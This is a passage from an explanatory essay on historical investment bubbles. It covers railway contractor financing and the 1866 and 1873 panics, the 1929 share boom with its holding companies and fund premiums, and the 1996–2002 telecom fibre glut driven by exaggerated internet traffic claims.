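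5. The company reaches its borrowing limit with the line half built. It gets Parliament's permission to issue more securities, and the bank lends again because half a railway is poor security for the loans it has already made.
6. When the bank runs short of money, it pledges the securities to other banks.

Suppose a stretch of line costs £100,000 to build. The contractors charge £200,000 in bonds, and the bank lends them 60% of that, or £120,000, against the bonds. The contractors can pay for the work and have £20,000 left over. The bank thinks it has a large safety margin, but it has lent £120,000 against £100,000 worth of railway.

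Lord Redesdale, the contractors' main opponent in Parliament, thought that they typically charged 30% to 40% extra. Odlyzko points out that some of this covered the discounts lenders and buyers demanded for taking such doubtful securities, so it wasn't all profit. One historian who looked closely at a selection of "contractors' lines" found that they didn't fit their bad reputation.

The Tewkesbury and Malvern, a 13-mile line that opened in 1864, shows what the securities turned out to be worth. Its contractor at first accepted one £10 share for every £5 of work. When he couldn't sell the shares for anything like £5, he switched to Lloyd's bonds. In June 1864 the company's secretary told a committee of the House of Lords that a share would fetch no more than £3. Thirteen years later the Midland Railway took over the line, and investors received the following:

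| Security | Face value | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Debentures | £89,000 | about 66% |
| Lloyd's bonds | £107,000 | 10% |
| Ordinary shares | £236,000 | 10% |

That comes to about £93,000 on securities with a face value of £432,000. Someone who bought shares at £3, thinking a 70% discount must be a bargain, got £1 back. The accounts showed debenture holders £236,000 of share capital ranking below their claims, but if the contractor took all of the shares at his original rate, those shares had paid for only £118,000 of work.

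As the boom grew, new finance companies took over much of the lending from banks. They copied the Crédit Mobilier, a French company that combined investment banking with long-term loans to industry. At first they made large profits by launching other companies and selling the shares, but in 1865 they turned mainly to railways. They disclosed little about their holdings, arguing that doing so would help competitors. When the London Financial Association disclosed its holdings in 1867, nearly all were in railways, with a face value of £2.2 million. Its shareholders had paid in £1.2 million, and the company's market value was about £0.3 million.

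Many people in this chain expected a large railway to rescue them. If a new line connected the territories of two rivals, its promoters could invite each to buy it before the other did. In March 1866 the chairman of the Great Western admitted to shareholders that the company had too often bought off competition by taking over contractors' lines.

### The failure of Overend, Gurney

Overend, Gurney was often ranked second only to the Bank of England among London's financial institutions. As a discount house, it bought bills of exchange (written promises to pay a sum in two or three months) for a little less than their face value. It funded these purchases partly with deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. Between 1858 and 1861, corrupt and incompetent managers tied up much of its money in bad long-term loans.

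By 1865 the partners knew the firm was insolvent, so they sold it to the public. Investors paid £15 towards each £50 share, and management told them it would probably never ask for the rest. A secret deed recorded the old losses. In October 1865, when investors had so far paid £11 per share, the shares were trading at £20.50.

Contractors and finance companies were already failing by then, and more failed in early 1866. On May 8 a court agreed with the Mid-Wales Railway that it did not have to pay some bills of exchange because it had never had the legal power to issue them. Overend held £20,000 of these bills. Other railways were thought to have issued millions of pounds' worth of similar bills, and nobody knew who held them. Overend closed its doors on May 10, and the next day Peto and Betts, one of the largest railway contractors in the world, stopped paying its debts. The government suspended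 the legal limit on banknotes so that the Bank of England could lend freely.

Historians usually blame Overend's failure on the loans of 1858–61, made before the railway boom was properly under way. Odlyzko gives railways a larger role. Peto's bankruptcy proceedings confirmed that his firm had depended on Overend for money, and evidence from 1867 suggested that Overend had also been reckless in its ordinary business. William Newmarch, the leading economic statistician of the time, concluded that the unsound financing of railways and contractors was the chief cause of the 1866 collapse. But Overend kept poor records, so nobody can say how much it lost on the old loans and how much on newer railway business. The £20,000 of Mid-Wales bills can't have ruined it, since its shareholders lost about £3.5 million. The case against the railways is stronger for the panic as a whole, because many of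 the other failures involved contractors or the companies that lent to them.

Overend's shareholders lost far more than they had put in. The liquidators demanded another £25 a share and eventually returned about £8, some of it as late as 1893. At Barned's Banking Company, which failed three weeks before Overend, shareholders had paid £10 a share and had to pay another £40.

### The Brighton line's hidden debts

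Early in 1867, investors learned that several of the big railways, which seemed to have survived the panic, had been hiding their problems. The worst shock came from the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, one of the most respected in the country. Its directors had kept three planned lines in legally separate companies, much as technology companies now do with data centers. Shareholders had agreed to invest £595,000 in them, but the directors had secretly made the railway responsible for £1.36 million. They had also kept a bank loan of about £500,000 out of the accounts by borrowing elsewhere for a day or two whenever they drew up a balance sheet. They had paid for repairs with money meant for construction, which made profits look higher.

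A new chairman later told shareholders that they had spent £4 million on extensions and would have done better to light their pipes with the money. Debenture holders elsewhere also panicked. Railways had about £100 million of debentures outstanding, and a large part came due every year. Even the Great Western had trouble persuading holders to renew. Railway managers asked the government for help, but it refused, so the railways survived at heavy cost to their shareholders. The debenture holders had little reason to panic, because nearly all of them had their money in safe debentures.

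An index of large British companies, most of them railways, fell 4% in the year to January 1867 and 11% in the following year, so a test for 40% falls would miss this episode too. The railway industry's return on all the capital invested in it fell from 4.37% in 1865 to 4.01% in 1867, then rose to 4.83% by 1872. Established railways had absorbed many of the losses, which used up profits that might otherwise have gone to their shareholders as the economy grew.

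### American bonds and Jay Cooke

American railroads relied more on debt and less on shares than British ones, so a smaller disappointment could bankrupt them. After the Civil War, their network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1873, and Europeans supplied much of the money. *The year the bubble burst* (Edwards, 2026), a review of Liaquat Ahamed's book *1873*, describes a lending boom on both continents beginning with the gold discoveries of the mid-century. The payments France owed after losing the war of 1870–71 added to the boom in Germany and Austria.

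The people who controlled a railroad could make money even if running it was unprofitable. They often earned more from construction, land and mineral rights than from operating the line, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the best-known case, insiders at the Union Pacific also owned the company that built much of its track, which they named the Crédit Mobilier of America after the French company. Because they controlled both sides of the contract, they had the railroad pay their construction company a high price. British contractors also charged more, but partly because they were accepting doubtful securities as payment.

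Jay Cooke had a different talent, selling bonds to ordinary households. Financial History (2023) recounts that his Philadelphia bank sold hundreds of millions of dollars of government bonds during the Civil War. By 1869, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, he had moved into railroads and was financing the Northern Pacific, planned to run from Duluth, on Lake Superior, to Seattle. Many buyers trusted Cooke because the war bonds had paid. But the government could raise taxes to pay its interest, while the Northern Pacific had to earn the money in country where few people yet lived. The historian Richard White told Smithsonian Magazine that, in hindsight, the railroad was probably the riskiest of Cooke's investments.

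Markets crashed in Europe in the spring of 1873. According to Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873*, European investors sold American railroad bonds until there were more for sale than anyone wanted, and railroads could no longer find lenders. Cooke's bank, which had tied up too much of its own money in the Northern Pacific, stopped paying depositors on September 18, and other banks began to fail. *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, which covers American bonds from 1866 to 2008, found that the defaults of 1873–75 came to 36% of the face value of all the country's corporate bonds, much worse than anything in the Great Depression.

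BRANCH's *Financial panic of 1873 begins* dates the depression that followed from 1873 to 1879. There is less agreement about why it lasted so long. Liberty Street Economics says the bank failures led consumers and businesses to cut their spending. Ahamed thinks that the depressions after 1873 weren't especially deep, and that the American one dragged on largely because President Grant's government insisted on returning the dollar to the gold standard. These explanations are compatible. Congress passed the law on gold in 1875, so it can't have caused the panic, but it may well have prolonged the slump. The defaults may have had a separate cause. A 2011 article from Stanford GSB, where one of the bond study's authors worked, attributes waves of default more to lenient bankruptcy laws than to bad business conditions.

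### Who lost, and how quickly

Take a railway that cost £100 million and turns out to be worth £60 million:

| How it raised the £100m | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| £75m shares, £25m debt | 53% | nothing |
| £50m shares, £50m debt | 80% | nothing |
| £25m shares, £75m debt | 100% | 20% |

The total loss is £40 million in every row, but with enough debt some of it falls on people who thought their money was safe. The first row is what Parliament intended. In the 1860s a railway's accounts could look like that row when its real position was closer to the last, because contractors had taken shares at half price and the Lloyd's bonds were additional debt.

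In America the losses reached people who had never bought a railroad bond. According to an account on Bunk, an American history site, Cooke's brother Henry lent out money belonging to the Freedman's Savings Bank to try to save the family firm. The savings bank, which held the life savings of many formerly enslaved people, failed.

The speed of a crisis depended more on when debts came due than on how large the losses were. Overend's depositors could withdraw their money on any day, and the firm failed within two days of the Mid-Wales ruling. The railways lost far more in 1867, but their debentures came due over several years and thousands of families held them, so that crisis took months. Shareholders in the 1840s had no right to be repaid, and their shares fell for years. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) found a similar difference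 in American data from 1866 to 2010. Waves of bond defaults did far less harm to the wider economy than banking crises, even when 20% to 50% of all bonds defaulted. In 1873 the United States had a wave of bond defaults and a banking crisis at the same time.

### Which warnings were public

The cost of borrowing was a poor warning of trouble. Short-term interest rates in London were very high at several points in the 1860s, but the boom continued because promoters were paying the interest with other people's money. In America, according to *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, falling share prices, volatile markets and a weakening economy helped to predict defaults. The extra interest that lenders charged for risk did not, even though over the long run it was about twice what they lost to defaults.

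Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, looked for a more direct warning by comparing planned investment with the country's savings, which Newmarch put at about £130 million a year. But both men relied on a list of new companies that had advertised for investors, and most new railways no longer advertised. The list for 1864 included £2.1 million of British railways, in a year when Parliament authorized £45.5 million. Newmarch reprinted the list in a supplement to *The Economist* and wrote that railways were only a small part of the new schemes. A few pages away, the same supplement gave a figure of £63.5 million for that year, which was too high but much closer to the authorized amount.

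Even the right total might not have alarmed them. Recorded railway investment peaked at about £30 million in 1865, less than a quarter of Newmarch's estimate of savings. Individual lines' earnings were a better guide. Between 1856 and 1866 the Brighton line's capital doubled from £8 million to £16 million, but its yearly revenue rose by only half, from £0.8 million to £1.2 million. If running costs took half of the extra revenue, as they had in 1856, the new capital was earning 2.5%, and most of it was in preference shares that paid 5%. Some shareholders complained. The Tewkesbury and Malvern's share price and poor revenue were also public by early 1865.

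Hidden debt was much harder to measure. Estimates of the Lloyd's bonds in circulation went as high as £30 million, and Lloyd himself could only tell the House of Lords that there were "some millions".

Odlyzko found one prominent observer who got the date right. In January 1864 Marmaduke Sampson, the financial editor of *The Times*, predicted a crisis in two or three years. He seems to have based this on what he knew of the promoters, and he gave no figures. He didn't name the worst of them, probably because he feared libel suits. Soon after he left the paper in 1874, it came out that the most notorious promoter of the period had been paying him large sums.

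## Electricity, radio and the American share boom of the 1920s

In the late 1920s Americans could buy shares in companies that made new inventions and in companies that did little except own other companies' shares. Both became very expensive, so this boom can help separate enthusiasm for technology from enthusiasm for shares. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell 82% between August 1929 and June 1932. It didn't return to its peak until November 1954, according to *Bubbles and Busts* (White, 2006).

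### Electricity, radio and earnings

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1920 only about 35% of American homes had electricity. By 1930 about 68% did, although only one farm in ten had it. Electric motors supplied roughly half of the mechanical power in factories around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929. Older factories ran all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Putting a motor on each machine let owners rearrange the whole factory, but many waited until they needed a new building.

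Radio spread much faster. The United States had 5 broadcasting stations in 1921 and 556 in 1923, according to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*, and yearly sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929. The 1930 census found a radio in about 40% of homes.

The economist Irving Fisher thought progress like this justified high share prices. In *The Stock Market Crash* (1930), he argued that Americans were applying science to industry as never before. The head of the patent office had pointed out that the country had granted more patents in the previous ten years than in the century up to 1889. Fisher is now remembered mainly for saying in the fall of 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". But earnings had risen too. The figures below, from White, are adjusted for inflation, and the prices are for January of each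 year.

| Year | Share price index | Earnings | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 110.9 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| 1927 | 138.8 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| 1929 | 263.6 | 17.1 | 10.3 |
| 1931 | 182.2 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| 1933 | 99.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Between 1927 and 1929 share prices rose 90%, earnings 47% and dividends 27%. Investors were paying about 12 times a year's earnings in January 1927 and 15 times in January 1929, and prices rose roughly another 25% by that September. These multiples aren't extraordinary. *The Stock Market Bubble of 1929* (De Long and Shleifer, 1991) cites an earlier study by Joel Sirkin, who found that the dividend growth needed to justify the 1929 prices was slower than the growth after the Second World War.

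### RCA

The most famous shares of the boom were those of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which sold radio sets and founded the broadcaster NBC. They cost $5.83 each in 1921 and reached $420 in 1928. In March 1929 RCA split each share into five, and in September the new shares peaked at $114.75. Allowing for the split, the price had risen about 98-fold in eight years. (Taylor calls it 200-fold, which doesn't match the prices given.) In May 1932 a share cost $2.63, 98% below the peak but more than twice the split-adjusted 1921 price.

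At its peak RCA traded at 72 times its yearly earnings, according to *More Lessons Of History* (Shread, 2001). For an investor who bought at that price to get a return of 10% a year, RCA's earnings would have had to grow about 8.5% a year forever, by the present-value formula and assuming it paid out everything it earned.

RCA survived, returned to profit in 1934 and helped to develop television, but its shares did not regain their 1929 price until 1966. Shares in Kolster Radio, which made receiving sets, rose from $10 to $95 between 1927 and 1929, and the company was bankrupt by 1930. Taylor writes that a company only had to put "radio" in its name for its share price to rise sharply.

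RCA did gain something lasting from its high share price. In February 1929, according to RCA's annual report, its stockholders approved buying Victor Talking Machine, the country's largest phonograph maker, with newly issued RCA shares. RCA wanted to make radios in Victor's factory and sell them through Victor's dealers.

### Holding companies and borrowed money

A holding company owns shares in other companies. Electric utilities suited this arrangement because lenders trusted businesses whose customers paid regularly. A holding company could buy control of several local utilities, raising much of the money by selling bonds, and a second holding company could then buy control of the first. The utilities often gained cheaper capital and better engineers, but each layer of ownership could add its own debt.

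Take a utility with power plants worth $100 million, which it financed with $50 million of bonds and $50 million of shares. A holding company buys all of the shares, raising half of the $50 million from bonds and half from its own shareholders. If the value of the plants changes, the shares change as follows:

| Value of the plants | Utility's shares | Holding company's shares |
|---|---|---|
| $125m (+25%) | $75m (+50%) | $50m (+100%) |
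| $110m (+10%) | $60m (+20%) | $35m (+40%) |
| $100m | $50m | $25m |
| $90m (−10%) | $40m (−20%) | $15m (−40%) |
| $75m (−25%) | $25m (−50%) | $0 (−100%) |

Each layer of borrowing doubles the gain or loss, so two layers quadruple it. The layers also concentrate control, since anyone with just over half of the holding company's shares, worth about $12.5 million, controls $100 million of power plants. The best-known group of this kind belonged to Samuel Insull of Chicago. Its main holding companies failed in 1932.

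Many investors added to this borrowing by buying shares with a 10% down payment. If they bought the holding company's shares this way, a 2.5% fall in the value of the plants would wipe out their stake. Borrowing forces people to sell when prices fall, though it doesn't by itself make a share overpriced. In *The 1920s and the 1990s in Mutual Reflection*, Gordon (2005) concludes that the low down payments made share prices swing more.

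Lenders charged unusually high interest on loans to buy shares, which suggests that they were nervous. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, by Rappoport and White, studies these rates. If lenders cared only about their average return, the rates imply that they thought the market was overvalued by perhaps half. Lenders may also have wanted extra interest for bearing risk, in which case the estimate is too high.

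### What investors paid for patents

*Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) uses the patents and share values of American corporations from 1910 to 1939 to test whether investors in the 1920s were simply dazzled by technology. If they were, they should have paid too much for companies with many inventions, and those companies should have suffered most when the excitement ended.

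Most patents are worth little, so Nicholas (2004), in *Why Schumpeter was Right*, used citations to find the important ones. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so a patent that attracts many citations probably mattered. By this measure, 1920s companies were very inventive. Patents granted between 1976 and 2002 still cited 21% of the patents that a sample of industrial companies had received between 1920 and 1928.

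A simplified formula helps to explain the 2008 results:

Market value = q × (physical capital + k × knowledge capital)

Here q is the general level of share prices, and k is how much investors pay for patented knowledge compared with factories and machines. For example, a company might have $10 million of factories, plus patents that investors value as much as another $5 million of factories. If q is 2, the company is worth $30 million. If q falls to 1, it is worth $15 million, but its patents still account for a third of the total.

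Nicholas found that investors valued knowledge significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that they responded to the quality of inventions as well as their number. He concludes that innovation was an important driver of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. The crash did not significantly change the value of knowledge relative to physical capital, so in the formula it mainly lowered q. For most of the 1930s, shares in high-technology companies did not earn significantly more than shares in low-technology ones.

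This is good evidence that the inventions investors backed weren't worthless, but weaker evidence that investors paid the right price for them. Citations fifty years later show that an invention was useful, but its owner may have kept little of the benefit. Investors can also favor the right inventions and still overpay. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche estimate in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* that during bubbles an innovation raises its creator's share price 40% more than later results justify.

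### Funds that cost more than their contents

Investment trusts, now called closed-end funds, offer a more direct test of the price level. A closed-end fund sells a fixed number of shares and invests the money in other companies. Investors can't return their shares to the fund for cash and have to find a buyer instead, so the share price can differ from the value of the fund's holdings.

Suppose a fund owns $100 of General Electric shares for each of its own shares. An investor with great hopes for electricity can buy the same General Electric shares directly for $100. That price already reflects investors' hopes for electricity, so those hopes can't explain why anyone would pay $147 for a share of the fund.

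De Long and Shleifer found that investors were doing roughly this. The median established fund sold for 37% more than its holdings were worth in the first quarter of 1929 and 47% more in the third. By December it sold for 8% less. After the Second World War, the median fund normally sold for between 25% less and 5% more than its holdings were worth.

The data for 1929 are thin. Funds treated their holdings as a trade secret, and those that disclosed them may not have been typical. In late August the premium was 8% at one fund and 277% at another. But two checks support the general pattern:

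- American European Securities published its holdings partly because its managers thought its shares were too cheap. It sold at a discount of about 25% in January 1929 and a premium of more than 20% in August.
- New funds had just raised their money, so their value was easy to determine. The median new fund that summer traded at a 25% premium within a day or two. The Lehman Corporation sold shares at $104, of which it invested $100, and they immediately rose to $126.

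Fund managers said the premium was the value of their skill. If a buyer paid $147 for $100 of shares, the managers would have to earn 14.7% on the holdings every year, after their fees, for the buyer to earn 10%. That is a lot to expect. The premium also fell between September and December, and it's unlikely that so many managers lost their skill in those months.

Promoters took advantage of the premiums by creating funds that owned other funds. If investors will pay 50% more for any fund than its holdings are worth, $100 of ordinary shares sells for $150 through one fund and $225 through a second fund that owns the first. Goldman Sachs built a chain of three funds. The Goldman Sachs Trading Corporation owned a large stake in the Shenandoah Corporation, which owned a large stake in the Blue Ridge Corporation. Sidney Weinberg, a Goldman partner, later told investigators that the firm had created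 so many funds so quickly because "the people want them."

Closed-end funds raised almost $1.9 billion in 1929, out of about $6 billion of new shares. Companies used perhaps another $2 billion to replace bonds with shares. American investment in buildings and equipment stayed at about $11 billion a year from 1925 to 1929. Much of the new money in 1929 went into buying existing shares, whereas high share prices in the Railway Mania led to a huge amount of construction.

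### From the funds to the whole market

The fund premiums don't directly measure how overpriced ordinary shares were, so De Long and Shleifer compared the market with an existing model of what shares should have been worth if investors expected recent dividend growth to continue. They chose this model partly because it justified a larger rise in 1929 than other models did. When fund premiums were high, the market also tended to be high relative to the model's estimate, and each percentage point of premium went with about half a percent of overpricing.

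De Long and Shleifer took a 15% discount to the value of a fund's holdings as normal. In July 1929 the typical fund sold at a 45% premium, 60 points above normal, and from this they estimated that the market was about 30% too high. Less generous assumptions about dividends raised the figure to 45% or even 80%. The market estimate is much less reliable than the evidence about the funds because it relies on a few years of quarterly data, mostly from the Depression. De Long and Shleifer themselves call it crude.

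De Long and Shleifer's estimate is still compatible with Nicholas's results. His patent study mainly concerns k, the price of knowledge relative to factories, while the fund premiums concern q, the price of everything. Investors could have been good at telling important inventions from trivial ones while paying 30% too much for both. De Long and Shleifer also attribute only about a fifth of the rise in share prices from 1927 to 1929 to excessive optimism, so innovation could explain much of the rest.

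### How the Depression obscures the answer

An index that is 30% too high has to fall only 23% to reach its proper value, but the predecessor of today's S&P 500 fell 85% between September 1929 and June 1932. Excessive pessimism may explain some of the difference, since funds were selling at unusually large discounts by then. But real earnings also fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933, as the table above shows, which would have lowered share prices even without a bubble.

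The crash of 1987 suggests what might have happened to shares after 1929 without a depression. White notes that the two crashes were closely matched in timing and size, but no depression followed the 1987 crash, and the Dow had fully recovered by July 1989. In July 1931, the same length of time after its 1929 peak, the Dow was 64% below that peak. The comparison isn't proof, because shares may have been less overpriced in 1987.

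The Depression was not pure bad luck either. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had raised interest rates partly to restrain share prices, and the economy began to shrink in the summer of 1929, before the crash. White calls the policy a grievous mistake that the boom helped to produce. If he is right, the boom was partly responsible for the collapse in earnings, although an investor valuing RCA could hardly have been expected to foresee it.

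The Depression also makes it hard to use later technical progress as a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* reports that patent filings by independent inventors fell sharply in the 1930s and never recovered, while companies' filings fell much less. Nobody can tell how much the inventions of the 1920s would have earned in a normal decade.

The fund premiums are the exception, because they compare two prices from the same day and don't depend on later events. Some people noticed them at the time. In 1929 the Boston firm McNeel's Financial Service asked in large advertisements, "Are You Paying $800 for General Electric When You Buy Investment Trusts?" Most readers couldn't have answered, because their funds wouldn't disclose their holdings.

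## Telecom networks and the fibre glut, 1996–2002

Investors in the late 1990s, unlike those of 1929, paid for a huge amount of construction. American telecom companies' capital investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. Much of the money went into long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2002, yet most of the companies that ran the new long-distance data networks went bankrupt.

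### Deregulation and debt

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until the government broke it up in 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then let local, long-distance and cable companies into one another's markets. Newcomers such as Level 3 and Qwest built networks across the country, and Global Crossing laid cables under the Atlantic. WorldCom grew by buying other carriers and owned UUNet, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic.

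Network builders had to pay for trenches and cables before they had any customers, so they borrowed heavily. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* reports that a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 warned of a "massive debt hangover" from about $250 billion in dubious loans for new fiber. Estimates of the boom's cost vary with what they include. In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) estimates real investment in the American telecom bubble at $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, and thinks about $100 billion of it was wasted on long-haul fiber. Relative to GDP, the telecom bubble was much smaller than the Railway Mania, which Odlyzko puts at 40%.

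Shareholders lost far more than the networks had cost. Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, counted 23 bankruptcies, half a million lost jobs and about $2 trillion in lost market value. An index of communications technology shares fell 86% in two years. Noam (2006) put the industry's worldwide losses in share value at $4 trillion and its debts at more than $1 trillion. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, once worth $168 billion, followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

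Equipment makers had been even more expensive. Lucent was worth $285 billion in December 1999. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion in the summer of 2000. That summer it agreed to buy SDL, another component maker, for $41 billion in shares. By the time the deal closed in February 2001, Hecht writes, those shares were worth $13.5 billion.

Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecom services was still rising during the crash and that mobile phone service was booming. The crash hit the companies that supplied equipment and long-distance capacity.

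### Two thousand times or eight

In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days". At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. If it doubled once a year, it would grow eightfold. A carrier that built for the first rate when traffic grew at the second would end up with about 250 times the capacity it needed.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, looked for measurements of internet traffic. Until the end of 1994, the government paid for the internet's backbone, the long-distance links between networks, and measured its traffic well. For later years, Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate traffic from scattered data. The table combines figures from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with a later figure from Odlyzko's slides at the University of Minnesota. The last column shows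 how much traffic there would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 5.9 billion |

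The claim had once been nearly true. Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, traffic grew almost a hundredfold as web browsers brought in the general public. Growth then fell back to its early-1990s rate. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" loosely, for growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, and one consulting firm thought traffic was tripling annually. Even tripling every year would multiply traffic only 27-fold in three years.

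Anyone could have checked the claim without data from the carriers. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko worked out that each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night. Odlyzko noted in *Internet growth* that most of them had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

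Even the internet traffic that did arrive brought in little money for its volume. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones generated about 1,500 terabytes a month, and their users were paying about $49 billion a year. Internet backbones carried at least 13 times as much data, but internet connections brought in less than $25 billion a year. Mobile calls therefore earned more than 25 times as much per byte as internet traffic, which made traffic forecasts a poor guide to revenue.

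### How the claim spread

In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, Dreazen could find no formal mention of the figure earlier than a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. The Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, repeated the figure, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was their only source.

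Financial analysts and rival carriers also used it. Late in 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, which proved that American fiber couldn't meet demand in the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. (By 2002 he was telling Dreazen that the markets had bought the idea "lock, stock and barrel".)

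UUNet's executives may have meant capacity rather than traffic. In May 2000 O'Dell told a Stanford conference that the capacity of UUNet's network doubled every four months, measured in "OC12-miles", a unit that multiplies a line's speed by its length. A company that doubles both has quadrupled its OC12-miles, even if its customers send no more data. When Odlyzko cited this talk on an email list for network operators, Coluccio (2010) asked what had happened to the traffic.

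Odlyzko (2010) thinks that O'Dell and another WorldCom executive, John Sidgmore, were mostly talking about UUNet's capacity, while the press and public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. O'Dell wrote in late 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. But UUNet deserves some of the blame for the confusion, because in September 2000 its chief operating officer told *The Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

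Confusing network capacity with traffic was worse than ordinary exaggeration because it made construction look like evidence of demand. So the faster UUNet expanded its network, the more reason its competitors had to expand theirs.

### What the engineers knew

In October 1998, before the most expensive part of the boom, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* estimated that Internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year. An investor who acted on the paper by selling JDS Uniphase shares at the end of 1998 would have missed a nearly ninefold rise in 1999.

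Better traffic data was hard to get, partly because of deregulation. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once it had competitors, Hecht explains, the figures became trade secrets, and no carrier knew the total traffic.

But many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the network operators' list what they had believed at the time. People who had joined small, fast-growing companies in the late 1990s often took the claim seriously, and one remembered traffic growing a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at the big carriers had watched the traffic passing between networks, talked to salespeople and suppliers, and concluded that UUNet was "blowing smoke". They didn't say so in public, in some cases because they felt it would be disloyal to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim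 also helped them, because managers who believed it approved their spending with fewer questions.

At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service called Odlyzko in. They had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, but some customers had seen the research laboratory's figure of twofold. Odlyzko convinced the managers that the lower figure was right. This was good news for AT&T. Its own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling rather than falling by more than half. To his surprise, many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, because the story that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

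People also kept believing that any new capacity would fill up, despite evidence to the contrary. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to America and reported in a press release that afternoon usage had jumped nearly to the new limit. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that average use of the link had fallen from nearly 60% of capacity to around 35%.

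Getting the growth rate right did not necessarily help. Global Crossing's business plan assumed that demand would roughly double each year, as it did, according to an email from Odlyzko (2023), who consulted on some of the lawsuits after the crash. The company planned to sell transatlantic capacity to new carriers that the established phone companies would otherwise overcharge. It thought that competitors would struggle to get the undersea fiber, the ships and the permits. They managed it, many of them encouraged by the 100-day claim, and Global Crossing's correct forecast of demand couldn't save it from everyone else's wrong one. (An expensive expansion on land also hurt the company.)

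### Many colors in one fiber

Until the mid-1990s, a long-distance fiber usually carried data as flashes of laser light in a single color. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends beams from many lasers, each a slightly different color, down the same fiber. Each color carries its own stream of data, and a filter at the far end separates them. Optical amplifiers along the way strengthen all the colors at once.

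In the mid-1990s the busiest routes sent 2.5 billion bits a second down a fibre on a single channel. The first wavelength-division multiplexing systems, including one from Ciena with 16 channels, came to market in 1996. In 1998 Lucent promised equipment with 40 channels of 10 billion bits a second each, 160 times the capacity of the old single channel.

Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fiber in America grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. WDM raised what each fiber could carry about a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Total demand grew only about fourfold. Internet traffic would have grown 16-fold if it doubled every year, but it was still a small part of the network's traffic. The first two columns of figures below are Coffman and Odlyzko's, and the last is calculated from them.

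| Use of long-distance networks | Capacity used, end of 1997 (total = 100) | Yearly growth | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Many planners not only believed in the wrong growth rate for the internet but also applied it to the whole network.

**Without WDM, the fiber that carriers laid would have raised capacity fivefold, while demand grew fourfold.** These figures attribute almost all of the glut to technical progress, which somewhat overstates its role, because carriers would probably have laid more fiber if WDM hadn't existed. The 500-fold figure also assumes that carriers had put the latest equipment on every fiber, when in practice they added channels as they needed them. The ability to add channels later made WDM dangerous to anyone who owned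 fiber, because a competitor could expand capacity for the price of some lasers, without digging.

Investment did run ahead of demand, but the technology advanced even faster. Odlyzko writes that technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". Investors bought JDS Uniphase because it was making bandwidth cheap, and Level 3 because they thought bandwidth would stay scarce. The two bets could both pay off only if demand grew faster than the technology improved.

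Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the last two years of the boom and bust that Dreazen covers. If a carrier's traffic doubled while its price fell 65%, its revenue fell by 30%. Its traffic would have had to nearly triple each year to keep revenue level.

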